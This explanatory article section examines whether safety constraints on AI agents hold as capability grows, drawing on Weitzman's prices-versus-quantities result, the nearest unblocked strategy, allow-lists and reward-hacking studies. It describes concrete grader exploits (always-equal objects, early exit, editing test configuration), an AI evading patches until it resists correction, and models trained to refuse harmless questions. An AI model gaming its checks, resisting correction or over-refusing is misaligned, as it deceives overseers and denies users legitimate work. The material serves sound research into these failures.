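MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could still write code that returned the expected answer to each test without solving the problem. Developers would have to penalize such code or screen it out. The method's advantage is that an individual action is usually easier to check than a long plan.

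MONA also limits performance, because an agent can learn only the plans that its overseer recognizes as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer probably would not have approved it, and a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they would try better monitoring first. They designed it for agents whose plans are too complicated for people to evaluate.

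## Whether safety survives gains in capability

Developers choose a safety constraint for the agent they have and then keep improving the agent, for example with a larger network, more training or more time to plan. A constraint that worked before can then stop working, even if the task and environment stay the same.

### A penalty as a price

A fixed penalty deters an unsafe action only while it exceeds the extra reward the action brings. The delivery agent loses 5 each time it drives past the school, which reduces the fast route's reward from 10 to 5, so it takes the slow route, worth 6. Suppose the agent becomes a much better driver and the fast route's reward rises to 16. That route is now worth 11 after the penalty, so the agent takes it on every trip, even though the school gate is as dangerous as before.

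A Lagrange multiplier stops changing when training stops. Suppose the deployed agent plans its trips by maximizing reward minus the old penalty of 4, and it improves by getting a faster vehicle. The fast route is then worth 12. Further training would raise the multiplier to 10, the level at which the two routes are worth the same, but without it the penalty stays at 4. A shield at the school gate would still block the route. Ramirez and colleagues make the related complaint that fixed penalties weaken hard requirements into soft trade-offs.

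A fixed penalty can also become too small within a single training run, because an agent usually earns more reward as it learns. Tessler and colleagues found that robots capable of earning high rewards needed larger fixed penalties to stay within their limits. But a penalty large enough for the end of training may be too large for the beginning. An agent that still earns little reward may learn to avoid the penalty without learning the task.

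*Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) reports that, under fixed penalties, a simulated running robot's constraint violations fell quickly at first, then rose again between about 100,000 and 500,000 steps as the reward grew.

### When a limit beats a price

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman studied the same choice in regulation, asking whether a regulator should tax pollution or limit it. If the regulator knows everything, the choice makes no difference, because for each limit there is a tax that produces the same result. This equivalence requires convexity, as does the duality argument for CMDPs.

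A pollution tax and a pollution limit differ when the regulator is unsure how much it costs firms to clean up. Under a tax, a firm cleans up until one more unit would cost more than the tax, so the regulator can't be sure how much pollution will remain. Under a limit, the regulator knows how much pollution will remain but not how much it will cost firms to meet the limit.

Let q be the amount of cleaning up, C(q) its cost and B(q) its benefit. Near the regulator's target, the advantage of a price over a limit is approximately

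Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the marginal cost (the cost of cleaning up one more unit). C″ is the rate at which the marginal cost rises as the firm cleans up more, and B″, which is negative, is the rate at which the marginal benefit changes. The limit is better when Δ is negative, which happens when the marginal benefit falls faster than the marginal cost rises. In terms of harm, a limit is better when the damage from each additional unit of harm increases faster than the marginal cost of compliance.

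Weitzman did not write about AI, so applying his result to training is an inference. Suppose the delivery agent can avoid the school on some of its daily trips. At the number of avoided trips that developers consider best, avoiding one more would reduce reward by 10 and prevent harm worth 10. They can require that number or set a penalty of 10 for each trip past the school. But the agent is a better driver than they expected, and each avoided trip reduces its reward by 2 more than they thought.

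Let C″ = 2 and B″ = −6. Under the penalty, the agent makes one extra trip past the school, which lowers its marginal cost from 12 to 10 and gains it about 11 in reward. The marginal harm rises from 10 to 16, so the extra trip does about 13 in harm, and the limit would have been better by 2. The formula gives the same answer. An error of 2 in either direction makes σ² equal to 4, and 4 × (−6 + 2)/(2 × 4) = −2. If B″ were only −1, the extra trip would do 10.5 in harm, and the penalty would be better by 0.5.

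One of Weitzman's examples of a steep change is a river becoming unfit for swimming at a certain level of pollution. Help with a weapon may be similar, if one more piece of information can turn failure into success. A chatbot's wordiness is closer to a gradual change, because each unnecessary sentence is about as annoying as the last.

Two more of Weitzman's results seem to favour limits for capable agents:

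- When the marginal cost is nearly flat, a tiny mistake in the price leads to far too much or far too little cleaning up. The original delivery example has a completely flat marginal cost of 4 per trip, which is why the agent always took the fast route at a weight of 3 and never at a weight of 5.
- The formula assumes that errors about costs are unrelated to errors about benefits. If cleaning up tends to be most valuable when it is most expensive, a limit gains an advantage, because a price lets firms cut back at the worst time. A more capable agent may give up more reward by complying and also do more damage if it doesn't.

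Prices do better when there are many independent producers, because those with low cleanup costs do most of the cleanup. An agent's different situations can play the same role as the producers. In the example with two depots, a single penalty of 3 reserves the fast route for northern parcels, which gain the most from it. A separate limit for each depot would waste some of the allowed fast trips on southern parcels.

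Weitzman adds that his comparison is irrelevant if the regulator can adjust the price or limit continually and firms respond immediately. Multiplier updates come close to this during training, with a lag. His argument therefore applies mainly to penalties that developers have stopped adjusting.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Weitzman assumes the regulator can measure pollution accurately. Suppose the better driver can also earn 12 by squeezing through a lane behind the school. Children use the lane too, so it is as dangerous as the gate, but the cost sensor covers only the gate, and the shield's rule doesn't cover the lane.

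With a penalty of 5, the agent values the fast route at 11, the lane at 12 and the slow route at 6, so it takes the lane. With the shield, it chooses between the lane at 12 and the slow route at 6, and again takes the lane. With a multiplier, training would settle on the fast route for a quarter of trips and the lane for the rest. The recorded cost would be exactly 0.25, but the true cost would be 1. An agent with no constraint would have driven past the gate, where the sensor would at least have recorded the danger.

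In Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, the entry *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that when developers penalize or forbid the option that best serves an agent's goal, the next best option may be a close variant that the rule doesn't cover. The argument applies to exclusions as well as penalties, because either can miss the variant.

The entry imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness. As it becomes more intelligent, it starts planning to give people heroin, and its programmers add a penalty for that. It then considers cocaine, and after they penalize every drug on the official list, it considers inventing a new one. Later versions plan to pay people to administer heroin, or to advertise it. After each patch, the AI behaves well until it becomes capable enough to find another variant. Finally, it plans to alter people's brains to produce their own opiates, and by then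 it is too capable for the programmers to change it against its will.

On this argument, an AI's good behaviour after a patch is evidence only about the options it can currently find. According to Arbital, the problem should arise when an AI searches for whatever best meets some criterion, in a setting too complicated for people to list every variant or define exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses is simple enough to check every square. Chess is too complicated for that, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so it doesn't need an endless series of patches.

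Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, ran an experiment close to the thought experiment. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a grader that had three loopholes. The model could return an object that tested as equal to any correct answer, end the program before the tests failed, or change the test software's configuration. After about 180 training steps, 40 percent of its answers were hacks.

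The researchers then made three copies of the model and closed a different pair of loopholes for each, so that using them no longer earned a reward. Sixty steps later, the copies used the one remaining loophole in 49, 54 and 61 percent of their answers. With all three loopholes open, hacking levelled off at about 65 percent, so closing two of them did little to reduce it.

In another copy, the researchers replaced the grader with complete tests, and hacking fell to 3 percent. When they restored the flawed grader 80 steps later, hacking climbed back to 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

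### Allowing only approved actions

Arbital's remedy is to let an AI use only the kinds of strategy that people have approved, rather than any they haven't forbidden. An allow-list containing only the slow route would keep the delivery agent out of the lane, even if nobody had thought of the lane. It would also block any dangerous route the agent discovered later.

The drawback is that the agent is less useful. If a new bypass opens that earns 14 and endangers nobody, the agent keeps earning 6 until someone checks the bypass and adds it to the list. This loss is likely to grow with capability, because a more capable agent finds more good options that people haven't examined. MONA has the same drawback when its overseer doesn't recognize a good plan.

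An allow-list is only as safe as the actions it permits. The entry "take the slow route" permits driving that route at 80 km/h unless it also limits the speed. A short list of permitted tools rules out very little if one of them lets a language model run any command on a computer.

Restrictions can reduce reward hacking with little or no loss of usefulness. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks that involved files and software tools. In the ordinary setup, the models could often reach grading files or skip required steps. Stricter checks, protected grading code and reduced file access lowered the hacking rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The success rate fell from 83.2 to 82.8 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. But these restrictions mostly removed options that an honest solution didn't need, and Thaman expects diminishing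 returns as models find subtler exploits.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection in a comment on the Arbital entry. He largely agreed with its reasoning but took it as an argument against building an AI that maximizes an explicitly defined goal. He thought people were unlikely to build a powerful AI to maximize something and then rule out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because the approach looks doomed.

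Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the disagreement was probably about whether advanced AI would search a rich set of options for one that maximizes something. He expected it would, even if developers trained it to seek people's approval. The argument is weaker for an agent that searches less hard, such as a quantilizer. Still, reinforcement learning is a search for high reward, so a trained model can learn a nearby exploit even if it doesn't plan ahead when people use it.

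Another reply is that an AI could learn the purpose behind its patches. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a LessWrong post, suggests giving an AI enough example restrictions that it can infer very different ones, such as not imprisoning small children. The post leaves open whether this would work, and whether the AI would instead learn to manipulate the people providing the examples. One commenter objected that real patches are less naive than the ones in such stories, because their writers understand the system and can make them fairly general. Another pointed to Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that played a naval wargame. It repeatedly found strategies close to those that rule changes had blocked.

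Arbital argues that learning from examples is unlikely to work because human values are too complex for a set of labelled cases to cover. Anthropic's practice of explaining its rules to Claude depends on a more optimistic view.

### Whether more capable models hack more

The arguments so far suggest that reward hacking should increase with capability, and early experiments supported this. In 2022, Alexander Pan and colleagues varied the size of agents' networks, their training time, their control over their actions and the noise in their observations. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true one. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold.

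Beigi and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. After the same training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked in 8 percent of its answers, compared with 48 percent at 7 billion and 65 percent at 14 billion. As training continued, the share of complete tests the largest model passed peaked at 49 percent after about 100 steps and then fell to 12 percent, while its score from the flawed grader rose to 86 percent.

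In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. They trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of an answer and strongly favoured refusals, so models learned to refuse harmless questions. A second reward also compared the answer with a reference. The table shows the percentage of answers that a larger model judged to be hacks.

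| Model size (parameters) | Form only | Form and answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 |

Hacking decreased as models got larger but didn't disappear. Even at 32 billion parameters, training on form alone made the model's answers worse than before in 55 percent of comparisons.

The two results may differ because the hacks require different amounts of skill. Exploiting the programming grader takes skill that the smallest model may have lacked. Refusing a question takes almost no skill, while answering it honestly requires understanding the image. If this explanation is right, more capable models would hack more when the exploit is harder than the honest task, and less when the honest task is harder. Neither experiment tested this directly.

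Other evidence suggests that models hack more when a task is harder to do honestly. Thaman made tasks harder without changing the available loopholes, and all 13 models hacked more. Claude Opus 4.5's hacking rate rose from 0 to 1.2 percent and that of OpenAI's o3 from 11.8 to 19.6 percent, though a small increase in any single model could be chance. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found that most models hacked more when the researchers allowed fewer guesses in Wordle or added disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

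A falling hacking rate on a fixed test can be misleading, because people give more capable models harder work. *EvilGenie* (2025) found less hacking in the more capable of Anthropic's reasoning models, but could not rule out that the hacking had moved to harder tasks. In *SpecBench* (2026), which uses long programming projects, stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though no model closed it completely.

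Training can matter more than general ability. In Thaman's tests, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each completed about 88 percent of the standard tasks, but o3 hacked in 11.8 percent of them and Claude in none. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but R1-Zero was then trained only with reinforcement learning for reasoning. V3 hacked in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such tests, does not infer a general effect of scale from them because models also differ in training, architecture and prompting.

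A remedy that works on small models can also backfire on large ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested methods that train a model on its own answers to make it more consistent. These methods reduced reward hacking in 58 percent of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. At 70 billion parameters, they reduced it in none of ten runs, and hacking increased on average. The researchers suggest that larger models carry out exploits more coherently, so training for consistency reinforces the exploits. In ten other runs at that size, on models with emergent misalignment, the methods reduced the misalignment every time.

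No published study appears to vary capability systematically while comparing a penalty with a shield or a constrained update. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) compares a shield with six penalty sizes and a range of Lagrangian settings, but doesn't vary the agent's capability. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with penalties of 1 and 1,000, using the same network design and training settings wherever possible. This makes the comparison fair at one level of capability, but doesn't show which constraint would fail first as agents improve. Researchers could test this by choosing a penalty, a multiplier and a shield for a small model, then keeping all three unchanged while training larger ones.
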